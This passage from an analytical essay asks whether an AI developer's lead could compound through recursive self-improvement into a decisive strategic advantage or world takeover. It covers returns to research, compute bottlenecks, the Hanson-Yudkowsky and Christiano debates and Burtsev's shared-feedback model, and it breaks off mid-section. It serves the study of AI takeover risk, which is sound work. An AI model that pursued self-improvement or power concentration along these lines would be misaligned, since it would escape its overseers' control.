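The retraction leaves open how fast a follower learns what the leader is hoarding. Another reader pointed out that technical progress might speed up much more than spying and leaking, which depend on many social factors. A spy still has to win people's trust over months or years. If ideas leak at the old pace while the leader discovers them ten times as fast, the leader can hoard many more of them before they get out. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader and said it was close to what he had in mind in 2019, but he did not know whether it would offset the automatic shrinking of the time lead. He said only that a decisive advantage is "more likely this time around than it was in the past… probably".

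Kokotajlo argued the point more confidently in 2025, in a discussion with Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher who wrote *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. If one country's technology advances at a hundred times the normal speed, he wrote, engineers elsewhere will still need about as long as ever to reverse-engineer its products, which will be obsolete by then. Like Bostrom, he expected spying to get harder once AI systems do the research. Davidson accepted this, but he suspected that companies give away more by selling products and publishing results than spies steal. He also asked why copying should speed up less than inventing, when a copier starts with more clues.

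Kokotajlo had been imagining followers without advanced AI, while Davidson had been imagining followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo conceded that if other countries had equally good AI, copying might speed up almost a hundredfold too. For a follower six months behind, the answer lies between these two cases and depends on how steep the takeoff is. In *AI 2027*, when AI has sped up algorithmic progress a hundredfold, a project six months behind does not yet have AI that can match the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that in such a takeoff, a six-month lead would mean about a million times as much effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He compared this to having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He agreed that copying might then be too slow, though he expected a follower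 to get AI about as good as the leader's once the intelligence explosion had ended.

So whether a follower can narrow the gap by copying depends on the capability lead, which in turn depends on the time lead at the start of the steep phase. A follower that enters this phase a few weeks behind has AI good enough to copy the leader's work, but one that enters six months behind may not.

The leader's own products can shrink its lead. Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A "fast follower" could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9, and would be in front without having paid for the generations in between. The follower starts from the leader's latest model instead of repeating the leader's progress, so its time lag drops to the delay between when the leader has a system and when outsiders can use it.

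People who replied to Whitfill thought that a leader would anticipate this and keep its best models for internal use while selling weaker or narrower ones. OpenAI, which has claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models on the output of OpenAI's, shows early signs of such caution. It hides the full reasoning of some of its models so that competitors cannot train on it. However, holding models back reduces the leader's revenue and does not protect against theft of the model itself.

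## Does AI research speed itself up enough for a lead to compound?

A fixed time lead produces a widening capability lead only while growth is speeding up. Once AI systems do the research, two opposing effects determine whether it does. Better software speeds up research by letting the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the analyst Ajeya Cotra's names for the two possible results. In a "foom", a given percentage improvement in software raises research output by a larger percentage, and progress accelerates. In a "fizzle", it raises research output by a smaller percentage, and progress slows down even though machines are doing all the work.

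### The returns parameter

Forethought's 2025 work on a software intelligence explosion, meaning one that comes from better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, expresses the balance as a single number, $r$, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality is roughly how much capable work a developer gets from a given amount of computing. If all the research ever done doubles, $r$ is 1 if software quality also doubles and 2 if quality quadruples.

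Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of software quality doubles the research done per month, because the same chips now run twice as many AI researchers. To double software quality again, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. The AI researchers get through it at twice the earlier pace. Therefore

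$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

At $r = 1$ the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. At $r = 1.2$ each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last, and at $r = 0.8$ each takes about 19 per cent more.

The table applies this to a race. The leader's first doubling takes three months, and the follower makes the same progress three months later. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better.

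| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Leader's software relative to the follower's, at the start | The same, after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 74 months | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | equally long | 30 months | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months | 1.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months | 1.7 | 108 |

So $r = 1$ divides leads that grow from leads that shrink. Just above that line the growth is modest. At $r = 1.2$ the leader improves its software a thousandfold and the follower is still at a sixth of its level. A follower only three months behind falls hopelessly far back within ten doublings only if $r$ is well above 1, or if the gap was longer to begin with. (This $r$ is not the exponent in Ord's $dA/dt = kA^r$. An $r$ of 1.2 here corresponds to an exponent of about 1.17 there, which gives a very gentle hyperbola.)

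### Diminishing returns

I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that this does not follow, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. The lead author works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and most of the others are economists. They start from a standard economic model of research, in which

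$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ is its rate of improvement, and $L$ is the research effort. If $\lambda$ is below 1, researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of discovery. A positive $\beta$ means that proportional progress becomes harder as the technology advances. The returns parameter is $r = \lambda/\beta$.

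There is evidence for both kinds of diminishing returns. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes one earlier analysis of many studies that found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, and another that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which the paper connects with duplicated effort. Cunningham and colleagues write that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this pattern as one of his main arguments against expecting an intelligence explosion. If each advance is harder than the last, a self-improving system faces harder problems as it gets better at solving them.

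Diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion. At $r = 1.2$, each doubling of software quality takes 78 per cent more research than the one before, but progress still accelerates because the research workforce has grown by 100 per cent in the meantime. Farming could have the same diminishing returns, but a farming breakthrough does not double the number of crop scientists, so farming cannot show what happens when the product does the research. Thorstad's argument therefore needs the stronger premise that $r$ is below 1.

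If algorithms have been improving at a steady rate, one can in principle estimate $r$ by dividing that rate by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have grown threefold a year, which puts $r$ at 1, the boundary between foom and fizzle. They don't claim that this estimate is precise. Other estimates they collect put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at 3.5-fold or tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model, and at 2.5-fold for the first and largest stage of training at the frontier. If effort grew threefold, those rates would give an $r$ of 1.1, 2.1 and 0.8, respectively.

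The figures for research effort are no more certain. Staff numbers at the leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year, and the number of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but developers don't publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now growing faster than the older figures suggest, the same rate of progress implies a lower $r$. Estimates from the past also rely on data produced by human teams. Thousands of copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, or coordinate better, and either would change $\lambda$.

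### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that computing power, which the table leaves out, could limit progress because AI researchers need it to train models and test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. When software quality doubles, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers, but it has no more chips for their experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, progress depends on the supply of chips, and most of the extra researchers have to wait for them.

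Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is high, a large staff can make up for scarce compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. When it is close to zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like taxi drivers and taxis, where adding drivers without adding taxis doesn't increase the number of passengers carried.

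Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for frontier AI research. They used changes in the relative price of compute and labour, because a developer that can easily swap one for the other will shift towards whichever becomes cheaper. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so compute need not stop an explosion. But in their second model, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is about zero, and more AI researchers achieve little without more chips. Whitfill and Wu stress that they had little data on research compute and wages, and they plan randomised trials to get a better estimate. In a paper a year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

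The disagreement therefore depends on whether discoveries made in small experiments still work in large models. If they usually do, AI researchers can run many small experiments, and every gain in training efficiency makes the next ones cheaper. Otherwise, they need runs close to the size of the largest models, which get more expensive with each generation.

Some evidence favours the pessimists. A study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that past improvements in algorithms helped much more at large scale than at small scale. They illustrate an extreme version with the formula

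$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. With $T$ fixed at 1,000, raising $A$ from 500 to 1,000 doubles capability, and raising it further does nothing. A brilliant automated research department would then run out of useful work until somebody built more data centres. But the historical pattern may also reflect what developers were looking for. They expected far more compute every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that do well on a fixed amount. AI researchers who were short of chips would have every reason to search, though that does not guarantee that such methods exist.

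A developer could also escape the bottleneck by buying more chips. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, creating a second feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calculations because it is slower. Adding computing power depends on construction, electricity and the consent of neighbours, and in the first three months of 2026 local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects. If compute is the bottleneck, a lead in algorithms compounds only as fast as the leader can add chips, and a follower with more chips might overtake the leader.

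People can also be a bottleneck, for as long as research includes tasks that only they can do. If those tasks used to take a tenth of the total time and AI finishes the rest instantly, research becomes only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency yields more AI work from each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. For example, if an AI system can't tell a promising experiment from a useless one, people still have to choose the experiments, even with a million copies running. A single system with good judgement would remove that bottleneck. The model deliberately leaves out limits on compute, so it can show when AI labour replaces human labour but not whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

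### How much AI adds to research now

AI does only part of the research today, so the table does not yet apply. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the current feedback is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. Their condition is

$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the proportional increase in research effort when a model scores one point higher on Epoch's index of general capability. The 6.5 comes from the past relation between compute and scores. At that value, doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points. If $r$ is 1, the condition holds when each extra point increases research effort by at least 15 per cent, so that 4.5 points roughly double it.

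They have almost no direct evidence on $\varepsilon$, so they make a rough calculation from Anthropic's Claude models. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, in a survey for the company's document on Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. The condition requires 15 per cent a point, which would have made research about ten times as productive over those 16 points. At 9 per cent a point, doubling software quality raises research effort by about half.

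The 9 per cent may well be too high. It rests on a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's employees, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Self-reports deserve some suspicion, since a 2025 study of experienced open-source developers found that AI reduced their productivity. Labour is also only one input to research, so engineers who finish their tasks in a quarter of the time do not make four times as many discoveries if they have to wait for chips.

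On the other hand, the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the first six of the 16 points added nothing and the last ten accounted for the whole fourfold gain, each of those ten was worth about 15 per cent, which is roughly the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, $r$ is 2.1 and the threshold is about 7 per cent a point, so the reported figures already imply a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak at present but getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will soon be strong enough. A firmer conclusion would be hard to defend, because the answer changes so easily with the inputs.

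Other figures from 2026 also show AI taking on more of the work. Anthropic says its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared its models with human researchers in choosing the next step in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. According to documents developers publish with new models, AI generally beats people who are given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solves few complex debugging problems. All these figures come from the developers, and none measures how much sooner the next model arrived because of AI, which is what matters for a compounding lead.

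Forecasts differ too, partly because they are about different events. In a METR pilot study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system able to build its own successor. Clark could be right without any acceleration, because if $r$ is below 1, an AI could build its successor unaided and each successor would still take longer than the one before.

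### Fast progress and feedback are different things

The pace of new models can be a misleading measure of how much AI research speeds itself up, as Burtsev (2026) shows in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. In his model, an AI developer has a reproduction number, much like that of an epidemic, which is the strength of the feedback from better AI to further research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if this number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1.

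More money, staff or chips can speed up progress without changing this number, because they help a developer find improvements faster but also bring it to the harder problems sooner. So progress can be very fast even when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Just above the threshold where feedback does sustain itself, the amplification is so slow at first that it looks like ordinary growth.

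If each developer builds only on its own work, a small capability lead behaves like any other small improvement in this model. It grows each cycle when the reproduction number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The length of a cycle limits how fast the lead can grow. With a reproduction number of 2 and six months between a discovery and its use in the next AI model, a small lead can at most double every six months, for example from 5 to 10 per cent, however much research the developer does. With a one-month cycle, it could double every month.

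Burtsev also expects the feedback to weaken as a line of research nears its limit. In his reference case, capability starts at 0 and the limit is 1. Research hardens at a rate of $2/(1-x)$ at capability $x$, which is 2 at the start, 4 halfway and 10 at 0.8. If the feedback has a constant strength of 5, the reproduction number is 2.5 at the start and 1.25 halfway, where he places human-level AI. It drops below 1 at 0.6, well before the 0.8 that he assigns to superintelligence. These levels are illustrative, and a new scientific idea could raise the limit, but the example shows how an explosion could start and then die out before reaching superintelligence.

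Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts". If training a model has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that stage's compute to zero would only double the efficiency of the whole process. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already 50 per cent efficient, it can at most double in efficiency. A lead gained in such a spurt would be temporary, as it is under any limit that both sides share.

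An acceleration could also be limited to work that a computer can check automatically, such as software and mathematics. AI research contains a lot of such work, so AI might become very good at improving algorithms while making only ordinary progress in messier fields. Such a lead could compound for years without giving its owner much to use against a rival. But narrow progress may spill over into messier fields. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while working to raise its benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from very little data.

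### How long leads last at present

Leads in AI have so far lasted only a few months on average, according to Epoch. The gap in performance scores between American and Chinese systems also fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which Abiri (2025) cites in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that a lead which disappears within months is not worth sacrificing safety rules for. These figures are good evidence of how quickly followers catch up while people do most of the research, but weaker evidence about a period in which each developer's speed depends on its own AI systems. The same few months could then be worth far more. Cunningham and colleagues expect that an acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power between companies or countries. If the feedback is too weak for that, or if developers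 share the resulting improvements, the short leads of recent years remain the better guide.

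## Could one project outpace all the others combined?

To dominate the world, a leader has to get ahead of all its rivals combined, not only the runner-up. In the earlier case, where returns to research are modest ($r = 1.2$) and the leader starts three months ahead, its software is six times as good as a follower's after ten doublings. Five followers, each with as many chips as the leader, could together do five-sixths as much AI work as the leader. Ten could do two-thirds more than the leader.

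The comparison also assumes that each developer improves only through its own research, which many critics deny. Kokotajlo (2019) reports hearing several times that a single project exploding by itself is "very unrealistic". The economist Robin Hanson argues that no project is self-sufficient enough to do it, because each project's progress depends on advances made everywhere else. Christiano argues that progress will be gradual, so rivals will always have AI nearly as good as the leader's.

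### Hanson's case against the self-sufficient project

Hanson debated Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and the exchange later became an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected AI to develop as farming and industry had. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on these disputes, illustrates Hanson's view with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine and then the railway. Many people made these improvements over decades or centuries, building on one another's work.

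Hanson makes his theoretical argument in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), which he reposted for the debate. He thinks futurists habitually expect too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. They imagine space colonies that make everything they need, although a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants one. A runaway AI project's progress would have to depend only on advances in AI, which a small group could keep producing at will, and those advances alone would have to be enough to take over the world. Hanson accepts that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade with everyone else, and the groups that trade remain far ahead.

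Yudkowsky argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that AI systems cannot easily pass on what they learn. Suppose two AIs with identical source code see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, and soon the two are in effect thinking in different languages. Two AIs with different designs would have much more trouble sharing what they learn. A system can change its own code far more easily than it can make the change useful to a system of another design. He pointed out that AI researchers in 2008 hardly ever bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new program, and that only a few algorithms came into general use. He therefore expected improvements, and the further gains that compound on them, to stay where they were made.

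He allowed that a drastic change in the field would weaken this argument, and the field has changed a lot. Nearly all the leading language models now use the same basic design, the transformer, so a published improvement to it can help every developer. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate's predictions, one participant notes that developers connect language models to vision models. He suspects they seldom connect two language models because both have learned from much the same text and have little to add to each other. Methods and data now move between companies more easily than Yudkowsky expected, although a company can still withhold them.

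Yudkowsky did better on generality. Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before any single program could pass for a person. Yudkowsky thought a world of narrow specialists was unlikely, because an AI with human-level judgement in one difficult job would need most of the abilities that other difficult jobs require. He compared such a world to an economy that can manufacture toasters but not light bulbs. Today's language models are generalists, as he predicted, but several companies built them within months of one another, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

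Yudkowsky added that people would be no safer even if AIs did trade improvements freely, because a human brain cannot install an upgrade. Humanity would be like a country in which nobody can invest. That may be right, but it is a worry about AI systems in general and gives no reason to think that a single project would outpace the others.

The debate also considered whether projects share their discoveries. Yudkowsky described three possible landscapes. If progress is smooth, nobody pulls far ahead even when everyone keeps secrets. On a steeper landscape, a secretive project can come to dominate as its lead compounds, but sharing prevents this. If the landscape has cliffs, a project can share everything until a certain day and still become able to take over the world with its next discovery. He placed nanotechnology in the second category and AI in the third.

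Hanson replied that almost any technology can look winner-take-all if each side expects the others to treat it that way, so Yudkowsky needed a separate argument for cliffs in AI. He found it hardest to believe that capability could double in perhaps an hour, far too quickly for a rival team to catch up or react. He did concede that a group could gain enormous wealth from software emulations of human brains if it suddenly found the last missing piece when the necessary computers already cost far less than human wages.

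### Christiano's rivals with nearly as good AI

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano objected that before the most powerful AI arrives, a slightly weaker one would already bring almost as much growth and military capability. His test is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so the world would have changed visibly before the fastest growth began.

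Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the dispute, reconstructs the argument that this would prevent a single winner. The runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they could fight back with some success. They would also soon reach the leader's present level, even if the leader had advanced further by then. According to the notes, even Christiano would probably expect one winner if a self-improving AI suddenly appeared in a world with no other advanced AI.

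How close a follower is to the leader in capability depends on the growth rate as well as the lag. Epoch reports an average lag of seven months for Chinese models. A follower that far behind has 90 per cent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every four years, two-thirds if it doubles every year, and less than 1 per cent if it doubles every month. These figures crudely assume that capability grows at the same pace as output, but they show that followers can still end up far behind after a gradual start. A gradual start mainly helps followers by giving them several years of warning and revenue in which to build their own advanced AI.

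In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responds to Christiano's essay. He agrees that every powerful system has precursors, but disagrees that they have nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but could not yet sustain a chain reaction. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but the prototypes were not slower aeroplanes. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, added only a small amount to existing techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery, yet they cannot build spaceships.

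Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make every version of a product more useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly in AI. Yudkowsky replied that a small number of genetic changes still opened up a huge range of new abilities all at once. He argued that such changes must therefore exist, and that AI researchers could come across one whatever they were aiming at.

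He also doubts that the weaker systems would transform the economy first, because laws and bureaucracy would hold them up. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves very little time if approval takes months. His main forecast is that the world economy will grow at about 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone.

The historical examples make a good case that steady technical progress can produce a sudden jump in results, but they are weaker evidence that only one project would get those results. A follower that is four months behind the leader before such a jump will make the same jump about four months later, unless the leader stops it. Being nearly as good may not help the follower at all during those months, which is a real problem for Christiano's argument. But the leader's advantage would again last only about as long as its time lead.

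### From a billion dollars to the world economy

Christiano quantified the objection in 2014, in the discussion under Grace's post on decisive strategic advantage. The starting point was an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader thought this requirement was too high. Christiano replied that a 10,000-fold gain would still leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

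The arithmetic is easy to check. World output in 2014 was roughly 80 trillion dollars, and military spending was a little under 2 trillion.

| Gain in productivity | What a billion-dollar project then produces | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | $1 trillion | About half of world military spending |
| 10,000-fold | $10 trillion | An eighth of world output |
| 80,000-fold | $80 trillion | As much as everyone else together |

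Even the last row holds only if nobody else improves in the meantime. If the rest of the world became ten times as productive, the project would need an 800,000-fold gain to match it.

However, the result depends heavily on the project's starting size. A developer that spends 100 billion dollars a year would need only an 800-fold gain to match the world economy of 2014. That is a little under ten doublings, fewer than a strong software explosion might deliver. Better software would not raise a business's total output by the same factor, since it also needs factories, permits and customers. Still, the numbers are a much stronger argument against a small team outpacing everyone else than against one of today's large AI companies doing so.

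The reader who thought the requirement too strict also suggested that a project need not match the whole world. It might only need to overpower the main armies, or steal wealth faster than the rest of the world could create it. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to plunder everyone else and get away with it.

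He did see one way for a small firm to jump to the top, through an abrupt change in the relative value of different resources. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent if AI research capacity went from a minor part of the economy to most of its value. In the economy of 2014, 0.01 per cent was about 8 billion dollars of annual output. The company could gain this share without growing 9,000-fold, because everyone else's farms, offices and factories would have lost most of their relative value.

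The change would have to be fast and unexpected. If investors and governments saw it coming, they would buy or build research capacity themselves, and the company's share would shrink before the revaluation happened. Christiano thought this scenario was not too likely, and that clearer communication could make it even less likely. A complete surprise is harder to imagine now that governments speak openly of a race for dominance in AI. But they could still misjudge which part of AI research will matter, and Christiano allowed for a revaluation of a more specific kind of research. His exception resembles Hanson's concession about brain emulations, since in both cases a small group already holds what suddenly becomes decisive.

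### When the explosion belongs to the group

Burtsev shows how progress could explode for a whole industry without any company being able to run away. With several developers, his model has a reproduction number for every path that an improvement can take:

$$K_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is how strongly an improvement at developer $j$ raises the research productivity of developer $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the rate at which research gets harder for developer $i$. When $i = j$, $g_{ij}$ measures a developer's feedback on its own research. Otherwise it measures how much developer $i$ gains from developer $j$ through papers, shared software, staff moves or access to $j$'s models.

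The numbers form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number of the group as a whole. Burtsev proves, for a version of the model without delays, that small improvements fade if the group's number is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The group's number can be above 1 even when every developer's own number is below 1.

For example, suppose there are three developers, A, B and C. Each has a number of 0.6 for its own research and passes improvements to each of the others at 0.25. Then the group's number is

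$$0.6 + 2 \times 0.25 = 1.1$$

If any one of the three worked alone, its improvements would die out, but when they work together, their improvements amplify themselves. The table shows the effects of one improvement that makes A 10 per cent more capable than it would otherwise have been, treating each development cycle as a single step.

| Cycle | Gain at A | Gain at B | Gain at C | Total | A's lead over B and C |
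|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 12.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 13.3 | 0.4 |

The total rises by 10 per cent each cycle, while A's lead falls by 65 per cent. This is the situation Hanson described, except that progress is explosive. An intelligence explosion can therefore happen without a compounding lead, so evidence for the first is not enough to establish the second.

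Burtsev himself compares three imagined industries. He counts the years from 2026 and uses arbitrary thresholds for human-level AI and superintelligence.

| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay before an improvement feeds back | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Years until the first human-level AI | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
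| Further years until the first superintelligence | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Little passes between the closed laboratories. The leader starts with a number of exactly 1 for its own research, the others start below 1, and their capabilities gradually diverge. In the open ecosystem, no developer could sustain an explosion alone, but strong sharing moves the ecosystem from human-level AI to superintelligence fastest, despite the lowest research effort. Global competition reaches human-level AI first because its rival blocs put in the most effort, but improvements spread slowly between them.

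These strategic parameters are illustrative. Burtsev chose them to separate the mechanisms, and he has no measurements of how much real companies share with one another. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because effort, delays and sharing all change together. The model does establish that a leader's own feedback and the whole industry's feedback are different quantities, and that only the leader's own feedback can make it pull ahead of everyone else.

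### What if the leader stops sharing?

The leader could stop publishing while still using what others publish. In the three-developer example, this would end the explosion that A benefits from. A's improvements would no longer reach B and C, so the number for B and C together would be 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, and A's would still be 0.6. Both are below 1, so improvements would fade everywhere.

A can run away by itself only if its own number is above 1, and secrecy doesn't raise that number. A can raise it only with better AI researchers or a better way of turning their discoveries into the next model.

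Secrecy is also expensive. A company that sells nothing depends on its investors' money, and in an economy growing at explosive rates, investors who wait three years for a return may end up poor compared with those who backed a company with products. Competitors that sell their technology could spend the income on more chips. The leader could avoid this problem by selling access to its systems while concealing how they work, as search engine companies do. A government could also fund a secret project by taxing the whole growing economy, which is one reason to think a state could keep its discoveries to itself more easily than a company could.

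A coalition of followers would struggle to stop the leader from using its research, because every member would have to keep it secret, and research is more likely to leak from many organisations than from one.

A company could also make up for a lack of outside help by doing enough of the research itself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo thought a 30 per cent share would be enough. Burtsev's equations allow a second test of that figure, independent of the earlier test with hoarded ideas.

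Suppose the leader's research supplies 30 per cent of the feedback that everyone receives, and the rest of the world, treated as one well-connected group, supplies the other 70 per cent. For the leader to sustain an explosion alone, its 30 per cent share would have to exceed 1, which means total feedback would have to exceed 3.3. That is a high threshold, given that present feedback is probably below 1.

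But the leader need not be alone. If the total is 2, the rest of the world has a number of 1.4 without the leader's help, and its own explosion continues when the leader goes quiet. The leader uses all of that research and adds its own, which nobody else sees. Once growth settles into a steady pattern, its gain relative to the rest of the world's is

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 - 0.3} = 1.75$$

So a leader with 30 per cent of the research gains 1.75 per cent in capability for every 1 per cent that the rest of the world gains. With 10 per cent of the research, it would gain only about 1.13 per cent. Kokotajlo's figure looks more reasonable on this calculation than on the earlier one, since a leader with 30 per cent could keep pulling away from everyone else's pooled technology while still depending on it. The leader would lose that advantage if the others stopped publishing too, which they might well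 do once they noticed. The equations also hold only for small changes, so they don't show whether such a lead would grow large enough for domination.

It is also unclear what would count as 30 per cent of the relevant research. A company with 30 per cent of the industry's chips or staff might make far more or far less than 30 per cent of the important discoveries. It would have the most reason to hide its most valuable discoveries, so outsiders would tend to underestimate its share.

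### How to tell joint progress from a runaway

World output is a poor early test of whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until the very end, so a few more years of it would fit his view as well as Christiano's. If output doubled over four years before anyone took over, Christiano would have been right about the order of events, but by then a leader might already be well into the steep phase.

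Observing when each developer speeds up would be more informative. If most improvements are shared, the leader and its followers should speed up at about the same time, and the lags between them, measured in months, should shrink. If improvements mostly stay with the developer that made them, the leader should speed up first and the lags should hold steady. Lags measured while people still did most of the research do not show which of these is the case.

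The clearest evidence would come if a leading developer stopped releasing models and papers. If its followers soon slowed down, they had been relying on its work, and if it slowed down too, it had been relying on theirs. If it kept accelerating on its own discoveries while the others fell further behind, that would be strong evidence for a runaway. Outsiders could not see this from released models, so they would need access to the developer's internal systems and to records of where each improvement came from. Burtsev's list of quantities that researchers should measure includes the transfer of improvements between organisations and the effect of better AI on later research.

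## Under what conditions does a model of two rival blocs predict runaway dominance?

A lead in AI can also grow through the economy. A country with better AI earns more, spends the money on chips, uses AI more widely, and learns from that use how to improve it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two rival blocs to find out when such feedback loops are stronger than the forces that usually let a follower catch up.

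Sytsma, an economist, defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower can no longer feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. Because the definition depends on the direction of the gap, a bloc ten times as rich as its rival lacks the advantage if the gap is closing by itself, while a bloc 10 per cent richer may already have it. Sytsma leaves open whether a decisive economic advantage would lead to a decisive strategic advantage.

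### The gaps and how they move

The model compares the leader with the follower in technology, deployment and hardware. Technology quality, $x$, is how much a unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI does the work. Deployment, $z$, is how much AI enlarges the workforce. If an economy runs $a$ AI agents for every worker, and each agent does the work of $\eta$ people, then $z = \ln(1 + \eta a)$. Hardware, $h$, is the stock of chips, data centres and power that the AI runs on.

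A $\Delta$ in front of a letter means the gap between the blocs, measured as a natural logarithm. A gap of 0 is parity, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap therefore squares the ratio. The gaps change each year according to

$$\dot{\Delta x} = \phi + \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta \min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

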